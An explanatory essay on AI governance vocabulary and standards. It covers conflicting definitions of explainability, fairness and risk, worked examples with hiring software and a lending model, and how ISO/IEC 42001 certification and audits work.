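NIST and Amazon both distinguish explainability from interpretability, but Toney-Wails and colleagues found that the two organizations' definitions are nearly the reverse of each other. For NIST, explainability concerns "the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation", while interpretability concerns whether people can make proper sense of the output. Amazon uses "interpretability" for roughly what NIST calls explainability.

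Suppose an employer's contract requires the CV software to be "interpretable", and two suppliers bid. One offers a short decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions that anyone can follow from start to finish. The tree gives each applicant a score out of ten. In a trial, recruiters take a score of 7 to mean a 70 per cent chance of doing well in the job, although the scores only rank applicants. The other supplier offers a large neural network whose workings nobody can follow, but the screen explains in plain words what the score means, and recruiters in the trial understand the score correctly. An assessor using NIST's definition would pass the network and fail the tree, while one using Amazon's would do the opposite.

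Researchers have many more definitions. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes the two terms and then uses them interchangeably, which it says is common practice. Schneeberger, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Tower of Babel in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reported the definitions then under discussion for international standards. *GFGE* (2026) splits the subject into five capacities, four of which have "interpretability" in their names.

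| Source | Interpretability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | People can make proper sense of an output | A representation of how the system works |
| *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* | The model shows a link between input and output, or its workings are obvious from its structure | The model, or a stand-in for it, can describe the reasons for its decisions |
| ISO/IEC drafts, as Schneeberger and colleagues reported them | How easily a person can comprehend the system's aim and the reasons for its behaviour | The system's ability to produce correct reasons for its own behaviour |
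| *GFGE* | Separate senses for data, for a model, for later analysis of a trained model and for an explanation | The ability to construct an account of an output for a given question and audience |

Several of these definitions depend on whether a reader understands the explanation. An assessor can inspect a decision tree alone, but has to test a score with recruiters to find out whether they understand it. The definitions also don't require the explanation to be true. *GFGE* warns that its five capacities guarantee neither fidelity to the model nor any benefit to users, and that both need separate evaluation. A fluent explanation of a rejection could satisfy a loose requirement for explainability and still give the wrong reason.

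People with experience in the field also disagree. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 researchers and practitioners who had worked with language software for at least two years. They asked each to define both terms and explain the difference, and found no consensus. The team interviewed only 15 of the 94 people it contacted, so the study can show that specialists disagree but not how common each view is.

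Lawmakers had trouble with the same words. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable users to interpret the system's output", but defined neither "sufficiently transparent" nor "interpret". During negotiations, the EU's member states proposed replacing "interpret" with "understand", which Schneeberger and colleagues considered equally vague. The adopted Act kept "interpret" but replaced "users" with "deployers". A study for the Commission had argued that documentation and training materials could satisfy the draft, without any technical method for explaining individual outputs. On that reading, the CV company could comply by writing a good manual, while a stricter reading might require it to rebuild the software. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) cites a similar complaint that the Act is too abstract for anyone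 to derive specific measures of explainability from it.

The international standards committee has made some progress. In September 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC TS 6254, which covers ways to achieve explainability (ISO, 2025). The draft's title mentioned only explainability, while the published title has "explainability and interpretability". The document is a Technical Specification, not yet a full standard.

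Agreeing on what these two words mean would still be worthwhile and fairly easy. Schneeberger and colleagues proposed that specialists collect the main definitions, vote on how clear and precise they are, and repeat the process until opinions converge. Nobody would have to give up much if "interpretability" took NIST's meaning or Amazon's, as long as the parties to a contract specified which one they were using.

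### Two definitions of fairness

Fairness is harder to define. The earlier CV test hid a disagreement between two definitions because it used only applicants whom recruiters had judged fit for the job. One definition uses the share of all women applicants whom the software shortlists, and the other uses the share of qualified women. These shares are the same when every applicant is qualified, but among ordinary applicants the two definitions can give opposite results.

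Suppose a tool screens two groups of 100 applicants, with 50 qualified people in group A and 20 in group B. It selects every qualified applicant and no one else, so its error rates are zero in both groups. Anyone who defines fairness as equal error rates would judge the tool fair.

But the tool fails the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination in hiring. Under this rule, each group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The 90 per cent requirement in the CV example has the same form. The tool selects 50 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B, so group B's rate is only 40 per cent of group A's.

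The developer could change the tool to satisfy the rule, but each change has a cost:

| Tool | Selected from A | Selected from B | Equal error rates | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selects exactly the qualified | 50 | 20 | Pass | Fail (40%) |
| Also selects 20 unqualified people from B | 50 | 40 | Fail | Pass (80%) |
| Rejects 25 qualified people from A | 25 | 20 | Fail | Pass (80%) |
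| Selects 80% of the qualified and 40% of the unqualified in both groups | 60 | 48 | Pass | Pass (80%) |

The last tool passes both tests, but it is a bad tool. This is no accident of the numbers in that row. Let *t* be the share of qualified people whom a tool selects and *f* the share of unqualified people, with both shares the same in each group. The tool then selects 0.5*t* + 0.5*f* of group A and 0.2*t* + 0.8*f* of group B. The four-fifths rule requires

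0.2*t* + 0.8*f* ≥ 0.8 × (0.5*t* + 0.5*f*)

which simplifies to *f* ≥ *t*/2. In these two groups, a tool with equal error rates can satisfy the four-fifths rule only if it selects unqualified people at least half as often as qualified ones. It would also fail a further definition of fairness, under which a selected applicant should be equally likely to be qualified whichever group they belong to. In the last row, 40 of the 60 people from group A are qualified, but only 16 of the 48 from group B.

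Two competent laboratories could therefore test the first tool, make no errors and reach opposite verdicts. A glossary would help them see why. Developers' toolkits label the comparison of selection rates "disparate impact" and the comparison of qualified people's chances "equal opportunity". *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of practitioners, found that many people who wanted to use these toolkits did not understand the difference. The interviews behind this finding date from 2021 to 2025, so the problem has persisted even though companies now use such toolkits much more. Developers who don't know the difference may report whichever measure their toolkit offers, and a buyer who sees only "passed a fairness test" will not know which one they used.

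People who understand the difference still have to choose between the definitions. The argument for equal error rates is that a qualified person has the same chance in either group and the employer gets people who can do the job. But error rates depend on who was judged qualified. Suppose 40 people in group B could do the job, but the recruiters whose judgements serve as the answer key recognised only 20 of them. The tool then turns away half of group B's capable applicants, and its measured error rate is still zero. Selection rates don't depend on the answer key, so they would reveal the gap between the groups, although they wouldn't explain it.

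Suppose instead that the answer key is right, and that fewer people in group B are qualified because they had less access to training. An advocate of equal error rates will say that the hiring tool is not at fault and that the remedy belongs in education. An advocate of the four-fifths rule can answer that employers should not simply pass on an existing disadvantage, and that a large gap should at least make them check whether the job needs the qualification. They disagree about what employers owe applicants, which no definition can settle, although better data could show whether the answer key is right.

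### Conflicts between properties

Some conflicts arise even when everyone agrees on each definition. The CV company could make its software more transparent by publishing the applications it was trained on, but this would expose the applicants' personal details. The American and Canadian documents in the Georgetown study acknowledge this tension. Canada promises to be as open as it can with source code and training data while protecting personal information and national security, which leaves officials to decide each case. *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms* (Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum, 2025) gives the example of a recommender system that relies too much on popular items. This makes the system more biased, even though its consistency helps its technical robustness.

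One proposal is a shared language in which developers would describe what each component does and mark whether it supports or harms a given property. The description is not meant as an endorsement. It would show a buyer where properties conflict, but the buyer or a regulator would still have to decide how much bias to accept in exchange for robustness.

A standard for hiring tools could handle fairness similarly, by requiring suppliers to report selection rates and error rates for each group and to say who judged which applicants were qualified. The supplier of the first tool would report selection rates of 50 and 20 per cent and no errors in either group. Whoever sets the pass mark would have to say openly which of these measures it uses.

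## Shared vocabularies and the split over the word risk

Standards bodies and governments have tried to prevent such misunderstandings by publishing official vocabularies. The four that matter most for AI are two from ISO and IEC, one from NIST, and one that the European Union and the United States wrote together. The main institutions nearly agree on how to define some terms, such as "AI system". But "risk" still has two official meanings, and a bank that applies both to the same software can reach opposite conclusions.

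### Four official vocabularies

ISO/IEC 22989 is a general dictionary of AI terms, written partly for people who draft other standards (ISO/IEC, 2022). Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance services, reports in *ISO and IEC Make Foundational Standard on Artificial Intelligence Publicly Available* that the standard defines more than 110 concepts. Explainability, for example, is defined as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way people understand.

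The dictionary came out in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT, and an amendment will add the new terms it needs for generative AI, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025), a catalogue entry from the German standards body. Consultation on the draft closed in November 2025. The entry for the European version, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), gives March 2027 as the publication date. ISO/IEC registered a second amendment in October 2025.

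In the same week as the dictionary, ISO and IEC published TS 5723, a Technical Specification titled *Trustworthiness* (2022). It uses ISO's usual definition of trustworthiness, which is verifiably meeting stakeholders' expectations. According to its notes, the characteristics that matter depend on the product and its setting, and verification includes measurement and objective evidence. The notes list 15 examples of these characteristics, from accountability to usability, but not fairness or explainability. An employer who worries about discrimination therefore has to name fairness as an expectation.

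TS 5723 takes most of its definitions from older ISO and IEC vocabularies. This saved the drafters from negotiating each one again, but it also kept the differences between those vocabularies. Five words, including reliability and transparency, have two definitions each. "Transparency" can mean that information is open, clear and accessible, or that a system or process is open and accountable. A contract that cites TS 5723 for transparency should therefore specify which of the two definitions applies.

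The two documents also differ from each other on robustness. In ISO/IEC 22989, a robust system maintains its performance "under any circumstances". TS 5723 replaces "any" with "a variety of". Nobody can test a lending model in every circumstance, but a laboratory can test it on applications from ten regions and five past years. If the model passes all those tests and then fails in a recession, it may still count as robust under TS 5723, but not under ISO/IEC 22989. TS 5723 remains current, although ISO/IEC are reviewing it.

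Researchers have started to use its main definition. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) bases a method for evaluating language models and AI agents on that definition. The paper cites separate standards for reliability, privacy and security, but none for fairness. Teams that agree on the meaning of "trustworthiness" therefore still have to assemble the rest of their vocabulary themselves.

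NIST could work faster because it didn't need an international vote. It published its AI risk management framework in January 2023 and a companion glossary two months later. The framework groups a company's work under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). The glossary, *The Language of Trustworthy AI* (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023), is for organisations in any sector and any use of AI. It can help two departments understand each other, but it doesn't give an assessor anything to certify.

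### The EU-US list

For the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, experts from both sides compared existing European and American definitions, then chose or wrote joint definitions. The first edition, from 2023, covered 65 terms. The experts did not aim for complete harmonisation because they accepted that the two legal systems sometimes need different definitions.

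| Term | European starting point | American starting point | Joint text in the first edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system behaves as expected, even on inputs it has not met before | Early estimates are close to later ones | The European one |
| Safety | Developers reduce the risk of accidents from machine learning | The system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | The American one, which comes from TS 5723 |
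| Robustness | The system is sound both technically and in its social setting | The system maintains its performance in varied circumstances | Both |
| Trustworthy AI | It is lawful, ethical and robust | It has the characteristics in NIST's framework | Both, one after the other |

The experts chose between two definitions of reliability, as the American text described a property of statistics and the European text described a property of a system. They defined trustworthy AI mostly by joining two lists. A tool could have every characteristic on NIST's list and still be unlawful in Europe, and the joint text gives assessors no method for combining the two tests.

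The experts then asked for comments and received 34 contributions in four weeks. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council published a second edition in 2024, with 24 amended terms and 13 new ones. The new terms included "prompt" and "confabulation" (a false but plausible answer from a generative system). They appeared well before ISO and IEC finished their own amendment; a small group of experts can move quickly when no national body has to vote.

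Nobody commented on 24 of the original 65 terms, which the experts took as "evidence of an emerging consensus". But there were only 34 contributions, so the lack of comments may equally mean that few people had looked at those entries.

The main gap was deliberate, since the first edition set aside 41 "pending" terms to avoid interfering with laws still under negotiation. These included "risk", "harm" and "risk control", although the experts' test for including a term was whether it was essential to understanding a risk-based approach to AI. The second edition added "training data", "deepfake" and the life cycle of an AI system from the pending list, but not "risk" or "harm". The experts had discarded comments about terms that were still pending.

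### A definition that spread

The second edition also added a definition of "AI system", which the experts took from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Under that definition, an AI system is machine-based, has explicit or implicit objectives, and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. These outputs can influence a physical or virtual environment. A separate sentence adds that systems vary in autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment.

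The OECD adopted this wording in November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, and the EU's negotiators used nearly the same words. Their main change was to move autonomy and adaptation into the definition itself. Under the Act, an AI system operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".

The definition then passed from the Act into prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), a draft European standard that JTC 21 put out for comment that year. The drafters removed "means a" from the beginning, because a definition in a standard should be able to replace the term in a sentence. They also changed "may" to "can", because the Act is describing what some systems are able to do, not giving permission. The draft names its source and lists both changes, so readers can check that the meaning is unchanged.

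The definition of an AI system was relatively easy to agree on because nobody had to give up a goal to accept it, but the agreement is still incomplete. ISO/IEC 22989 describes an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs for "human-defined objectives", and its definition does not mention inference. A company that uses both ISO/IEC 22989 and the European draft therefore has two definitions of the system it is assessing.

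The word "infers" also leaves it unclear which systems count as AI. Suppose a bank uses a list of rules that its staff wrote by hand, such as "refuse anyone with two unpaid debts". This is an engineered system that makes decisions for a human-defined objective, so it seems to fit the ISO/IEC definition, but it is doubtful whether it infers anything. At a second bank, a statistician uses old loans to work out how many points to give for income, age of account and so on, and the software only adds up the points. One could argue that the statistician made the inference, not the software.

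The European Commission issued guidelines in February 2025 that exclude basic data processing and simple prediction systems from the Act's definition. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could interpret the definition differently. The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" is also unclear because it sets no minimum. If the points system falls outside the definition, the Act's requirements for high-risk AI don't apply to it, even if it turns away as many good customers as a neural network would.

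### Two meanings of "risk"

ISO 31000, ISO's general guide to managing risk, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" (ISO, *Risk management*, 2018). The notes reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk* define an effect as a deviation from what was expected, which can be positive, negative or both. On this definition, the chance that a product sells much better than planned is a risk, just like the chance that it fails.

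The AI Act has a narrower definition, under which risk depends on how likely harm is and how serious it would be, so good outcomes don't count. The introduction to prEN 18228 names the same two components.

ISO has published both definitions, so this is not a dispute between Europe and the rest of the world. The European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), a presentation explaining the Act, links the Act's definition to ISO Guide 51, which deals with safety, and to EU laws on products such as toys and machinery. The definition in ISO 31000 also appears in ISO's vocabulary for risk management, Guide 73. NIST's framework has elements of both. It measures risk by the probability of an event and the size of its consequences, but the consequences can be good or bad.

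Each definition suits its original purpose. A company's directors have to weigh possible gains against possible losses, and a method that recorded only losses would give them no reason to launch anything. A toy inspector looks only at possible harm, because strong sales do not make a choking hazard any safer.

The scopes of the two standards show the same division. ISO 31000 gives guidelines on "managing risk faced by organizations". prEN 18228 deals with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and includes damage to property or the environment only when that damage can affect them. According to its scope, it "is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations."

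The European drafters seem to have narrowed the scope. DIN's catalogue entry *AI Risk Management*, which appears to describe an earlier version, covered risks to health, safety and fundamental rights "with impact for individuals, organisations, market and society". The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the committee finished a draft with a revised scope in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission.

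### One lending model, two risk files

A fictional bank receives 100,000 loan applications a year. Its staff used to assess them for 100 euros each. The bank has built an AI model that assesses them for 10 euros each, which saves 9 million euros a year.

The staff used to refuse 1,000 applicants a year who would have repaid their loans. The model refuses 3,000, or 3 per cent of all applicants, while the number of unpaid loans stays the same. A repaid loan earns the bank 500 euros, so the 2,000 additional mistakes cost it 1 million euros. Overall, the bank's profit rises by 8 million euros.

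The bank's risk manager follows ISO 31000, taking profit as the objective and last year's results as the expectation. A colleague uses the same figures to prepare a second file for the AI Act, following prEN 18228.

| Fact | File under ISO 31000 | File under the AI Act and prEN 18228 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments cost less | A positive effect of 9 million euros | No entry |
| The model wrongly refuses 2,000 more people | A negative effect of 1 million euros | The probability of a wrongful refusal rises from 1 to 3 per cent; severity depends on what people lose |
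| Both together | A positive effect of 8 million euros | A higher risk than before |
| What the bank decides next | Whether the result serves its objectives | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable under criteria it has set |

In the ISO 31000 file, effects can be positive or negative, so 9 million minus 1 million leaves a gain of 8 million. For the other file, a common method is to multiply the probability *p* of each harm by its severity *s* and add up the results, though the Act requires only that probability and severity be combined, not that they be multiplied. Since neither *p* nor *s* can be negative, a gain to the bank can't cancel a harm to an applicant, and the total falls only if harm becomes less likely or less severe.

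The ISO 31000 file may omit even the loss of 1 million euros. Suppose the bank writes the 3 per cent into next year's budget and the model then wrongly refuses exactly 3 per cent. On a literal reading of the definition, the risk manager has no deviation to record because the results match expectations, while the other file still includes all 3,000 refusals. The risk under ISO 31000 would be that the figure turns out to be 2 or 5 per cent.

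The colleague has more work to do in assessing severity. A wrongful refusal does not automatically violate a fundamental right, and its consequences range from a delayed holiday to a lost home. It also matters whom the model refuses. Suppose 10,000 of the applicants belong to an ethnic minority and the model wrongly refuses 900 of them, or 9 per cent. Among the other 90,000 it wrongly refuses 2,100, or 2.3 per cent. The average is still 3 per cent, but the colleague now has to record possible discrimination. The lost income is still 500 euros per person, so the risk manager would notice a change only by considering fines or bad publicity.

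The two files can also lead to different decisions. Suppose staff could recheck 10,000 borderline refusals at 100 euros each and would find 1,000 people who should have had a loan. The recheck would cost 1 million euros and bring in 500,000, so a manager who looks only at profit would reject it. Under the Act, the bank must first reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then adopt suitable measures against those it can't eliminate. The recheck would cut the probability of a wrongful refusal from 3 to 2 per cent. It would still be technically feasible despite its net cost of 500,000 euros, so the bank would need a reason other than that cost for not doing it.

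The risk manager could have chosen a better objective under ISO 31000. Guide 73, as quoted in InterPARES Trust's *ISO 73, 2009*, lists health, safety and environmental goals alongside financial ones. If the bank had aimed to wrongly refuse no more than 1 per cent of applicants, the model's 3 per cent would be a serious negative effect. But ISO 31000 leaves that choice to the bank, so two banks with the same model and applicants could choose different objectives and report different risks. The Act, by contrast, does not allow a provider of high-risk AI to leave out fundamental rights.

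The European definition also has a limit. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so the bank could decide that 3 per cent is acceptable and proceed. The definition ensures that the 3,000 people appear in the file, where an assessor can question the decision, but the bank still doesn't have to give any of them a loan.

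### Why a translation table doesn't solve the problem

NIST and Amazon use "explainability" and "interpretability" with nearly swapped meanings. A two-line table is enough to translate between them, because an engineer can replace one word with the other and the sentence remains true.

A table could help the bank's staff see that "risk" has two meanings, but it could not turn one file into the other. The ISO 31000 file records the 3,000 wrongful refusals only as 1.5 million euros of lost income. That total would be the same whether the model refused 3 per cent of every group or 9 per cent of a minority and 2.3 per cent of everyone else, so the staff cannot tell from it which happened. The AI Act file, in turn, leaves out the 9 million euros in savings. To fill the gaps, the staff must go back to the applications and the accounts.

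The bank can keep both files if it builds them from the same data and labels them clearly, for example as "risk to applicants" and "risk to the bank". It must not subtract its gains from the applicants' losses. The extra work is manageable for one company. Customers and regulators have more difficulty if they are told only that the bank has "managed its AI risks", because they don't know which file this refers to.

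Standards committees have the same difficulty. ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk, is meant for use with ISO 31000 and follows its structure, according to the AI Standards Hub. In the Commission's presentation, Josep Soler Garrido of its Joint Research Centre said that this guidance and ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, did not fit the AI Act, partly because of how they define risk. Other problems included a focus on organisations instead of products and too few firm requirements, so a shared definition alone would not have made the documents suitable.

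Europe nevertheless adopted the international guidance as EN ISO/IEC 23894 (2024), and its committee is now writing prEN 18228 with the other meaning of "risk". The draft's one-page annex on ISO 31000 is informative, so it imposes no requirements. ISO is revising ISO 31000 and closed a consultation on a committee draft on 1 March 2026. The catalogue entry for the revision, ISO's *Risk management* (2026), still has the 2018 scope, which covers guidelines on risk faced by organisations. If that scope stays, companies that sell high-risk AI in Europe will probably have to work with both definitions for years.

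## Certifying the organisation: ISO/IEC 42001

A company that has written its risk files can ask an outside body to certify how it manages AI. The certifier uses ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard that ISO (2023) published with IEC for organisations of any size that provide or use AI. Much of its text also appears in ISO's other management standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality, so a company can meet them with a single management system. The shared text also requires a maker of CV software, for example, to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue for it.

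### What the company does first

Suppose the CV company has 60 employees and sells two products, the shortlisting software and a chatbot that answers applicants' questions. It has to choose and document the scope of its management system, which could cover both products or only one. If the scope covers only one department, the standard's duties for "top management" fall on whoever runs that department, and the company's directors may have no part in them.

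Within the scope, managers write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, set objectives and decide which risks the company will accept. The risk assessment then covers what could help or hinder the objectives, how likely each event is, and how it would affect the company, individuals and society. ISO/IEC 42001 uses the broad meaning of risk, which includes good outcomes, but a note lets a company use its own sector's definition, such as the one used in product safety.

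A separate impact assessment covers the people the software affects. The company has to consider the intended use and any misuse it can foresee. For example, a busy recruiter might reject everyone who scores below 6 without opening their CVs. The company must record the results and use them in its risk assessment. It decides which outsiders, if any, can see them, so the standard gives a rejected applicant no right to read them.

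The next task is to choose controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk. Annex A of the standard has 38 of them under nine objectives, according to RiskProfs, a website on risk management. The company decides which controls it needs and compares its list with the annex to check for gaps. It can leave out a control from the annex if it gives a reason, and it can add its own. All these decisions go into a document called the statement of applicability. A few fictional entries might look like this:

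| Control | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test each version before release | Included | An update could change the shortlisting rates |
| Check the quality of training data | Included | Past recruiters may have been biased |
| Divide responsibilities with AI suppliers | Left out | The company builds its own models and buys no AI components |
| Have a recruiter reread borderline rejections | Added by the company | The impact assessment found that some recruiters rely on the score alone |

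The company must compare its controls with those in Annex A, but it doesn't have to adopt all 38, even though the annex is "normative", which normally means mandatory. Managers then approve a plan for dealing with the risks and accept whatever risk remains. The standard contains no figure for fairness, so the company could set its own pass mark for the women's shortlisting rate at 70 per cent of the men's and still conform, as long as no law or contract required more.

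Before the certifier arrives, the company audits itself and its managers review the results. It can use its own staff for the audit or hire someone. If the internal auditor finds that three updates went out untested, the company has to run the missing tests, find out why staff skipped them and prevent it from happening again. *Spotlight on*, a guide from the national standards body Standards Australia, lists the records a company would typically keep, including risk and impact assessments, evidence of staff competence and logs of how the systems ran.

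### The audit and the three-year cycle

The certifier's first audit has two stages. Stage 1 deals with the documents, and in stage 2 the auditor tests whether the company has put them into practice, according to ISMS.online, which sells compliance software. According to the *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from the certifier LRQA, the visit that prepares for stage 2 usually lasts two days and includes a review with top management of the company's business and direction. The auditor also needs to understand the AI systems' effects and life cycle, from design to retirement.

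Stage 1 often turns up small problems, such as a missing signature on an approval, and ISMS.online advises companies to allow two to four weeks to fix them. Companies need to correct major failures before stage 2 and have a plan for the minor ones. During stage 2, the auditor interviews the people responsible for controls, goes through the development process with them and looks at a sample of the evidence.

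A sample can miss failures. Suppose the company released 40 updates last year and skipped the fairness test on five of them. An auditor who checks six updates at random has a 42 per cent chance of missing all five. Checking 12 would reduce that to 15 per cent but take longer and cost more.

The certifier can't make the audit as short as it likes to save money, because ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, has an annex of rules on audit time. In the final draft, ISO (2025) based the time on the number of people involved in developing and running the AI, adjusted for other factors. According to Sensiba, an accounting firm, a company converts the hours of part-time AI workers into a full-time equivalent. If 12 of the CV company's 60 employees work on AI all the time and eight spend a quarter of their time on it, the company counts 14 people.

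ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, requires that after stage 2, someone at the certifier who took no part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate. A certificate lasts three years. The certifier carries out a shorter surveillance audit in each of the first two years and a fuller audit in the third, before renewing the certificate. The certifier can also reduce the certificate's scope.

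With 40 updates a year, the CV company would release about 120 versions during the life of one certificate. The auditors would visit only for the initial audit, two surveillance audits and the renewal, so they would rely heavily on the company's own records of what changed between visits.

### Who checks the certifier

The CV company pays its certifier, so the certifier has a financial interest in keeping it as a customer. ISO/IEC 17021-1 therefore has rules on impartiality, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds more for AI. Under the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not carry out their internal audits, even if it calls them "inspections" or "assessments". It may teach a public course on AI management. It may also tell the CV company that its test records are hard to follow, but it may not recommend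 a particular solution.

The draft also requires certifiers to have insurance, or an equivalent arrangement, in proportion to their clients' turnover. This does not cover product liability, so if the software wrongly rejects an applicant, the certifier's policy does not replace the CV company's own.

An audit team needs to know about AI, the relevant law and the client's business. ISO doesn't expect one person to know all of this, so a certifier can, for example, pair a specialist in language models with someone who has worked in recruitment. But the certifier decides how much its auditors must know in each area, which is one reason it matters whether anyone checks the certifier.

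Accreditation bodies do this. DQS, a German certifier, is accredited by ANAB, an American body. In March 2026, BSI (2026) announced that it was the first certifier with three accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001, from ANAB, UKAS in the United Kingdom and RvA in the Netherlands.

ISO/IEC 42006 sets the rules for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO and IEC published it in July 2025, about 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001 itself. Until then, accreditation bodies had to rely on the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 and any requirements they added themselves. A buyer who sees a certificate from early 2025 could ask whether the certifier has since moved to the new rules.

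An employer can look up a certificate in CertSearch, a database created by the International Accreditation Forum, an association of accreditation bodies. Johnston, the database's technical administrator, describes it in *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications* (2025) as a way to verify accredited certificates and receive an alert when their status changes. Searching helps because the words "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on a website could refer to a certificate that has expired or that an unaccredited firm issued.

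### Who holds a certificate, and for what

Accredited certification for AI is still small in scale compared with certification to older standards. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) counted 1,611,729 valid certificates for ISO 9001 and 739,390 for ISO 14001, the environmental standard, at the end of 2025. Global ACI is the successor to the International Accreditation Forum. The survey, released in autumn 2026, was the first to include ISO/IEC 42001. It counted more than 3.28 million certificates in total, and the three largest standards account for 2.95 million of them. That leaves about 330,000 for all the other standards together, so the number for ISO/IEC 42001 must be lower than that and is probably far lower.

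Several of the best-known AI companies have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Amazon Web Services announced its certificate in November 2024, and Microsoft and Google have since obtained certificates for some of their AI services. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* dates the certificate of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to January 2025 and calls it the first, although Amazon's was earlier. The same handbook lists "IBM Granite", a family of models. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can only cover IBM's management of those models, but readers could easily take the shorthand to mean that the models themselves passed a test.

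The scope on the certificate is therefore worth reading. Auditdata (2026), a Danish company that makes software and equipment for hearing clinics, has published its certificate, which covers the use of AI "to support software development, operation, and continual improvement of products" and in consulting and internal work. The auditors last visited on 2 April 2026, the certifier made its decision a week later, and the first surveillance audit is due by 9 April 2027.

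Suppose a clinic wants to buy a hearing test with an AI feature from this company. The certificate's scope names no product and mostly describes how employees use AI at work, for instance to write code. The clinic would have to ask whether the feature falls within that scope, and it would still need other evidence that the test gives correct results. By its own terms, the certificate doesn't authorise the company to label its products. The clinic should also ask for the statement of applicability, which the certificate cites by version and date, because the controls appear only there.

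Some certificates have a scope closer to what a customer buys. Suprema, a South Korean company, makes devices that open doors when they recognise a face or fingerprint. Its certificate covers the AI in two named series of devices and a software platform. *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the auditors looked at policies, accountability, risk controls and oversight. A hospital can learn from the certificate that Suprema manages the AI in these devices under a certified system, but not how often they let the wrong person into the pharmacy.

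### Can a good process stand in for a good product?

Critics of ISO/IEC 42001 object that a company can have all the right processes and still sell a bad AI system. The standard allows for this in a note to its definition of a control, which says that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

The criticism is fair but easy to overstate. The standard's definition of performance covers the results of the AI systems as well as the management system, and the company must monitor and measure these results. An auditor could therefore see the CV software's shortlisting rates in the records, but would compare them with limits the company chose.

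Documents can also look better than the system they describe. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) used a detailed catalogue of questions to assess software that recognises emotions in faces. When they tested the software while improving it, they found problems with its consistency and gaps in the documentation and test procedures. They had built this version themselves but still needed to run it to find its faults.

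Defenders of management standards reply that products change too quickly for anything else to be practical. The CV software has 40 updates a year, so a certificate for version 4.1 would be out of date in about nine days. A rule that staff must test every version applies to all 40, and an auditor can check whether they follow it. The same audit can cover the chatbot. If a company has hundreds of AI systems, an auditor could hardly test each one every time it changed.

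I find no contradiction between these positions if the company really follows its processes and the processes really improve its products.

 Both conditions are open to test, because ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 have existed for long enough to leave a record.

### What happened with the older standards

In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not and following both groups over time. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matching can't fully rule out that better-run companies were more likely to choose certification. The study also did not measure whether customers received fewer faulty products.

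The evidence on ISO 14001 is more relevant to AI, since pollution mostly harms people outside the company. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash examined about 3,700 American industrial sites in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) and found that those which joined ISO 14001 complied better with government regulations. Like ISO/IEC 42001, ISO 14001 sets no limits on results. The sites still had definite targets because the government had set limits and inspectors enforced them, whereas many uses of AI have no such limits yet.

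Some companies adopt a standard mainly on paper. Olivier Boiral studied nine certified organisations in Canada for *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007) and found that much of the system was ceremonial, with little connection to daily work. Nine cases are too few to show how common this is, but Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann also found large differences among certified sites in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011). Sites that applied ISO 14001 thoroughly had better environmental performance than those that did not, although both could show a buyer the same certificate.

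Customers may have some influence over which kind they get. Christmann and Glen Taylor surveyed certified companies in China for a 2006 paper on ISO 9000, the family of standards that includes ISO 9001. Companies applied the standard more seriously when their customers cared about it and monitored them. An employer who asks the CV company for its statement of applicability and latest test results may therefore do more good than one who asks only for the certificate.

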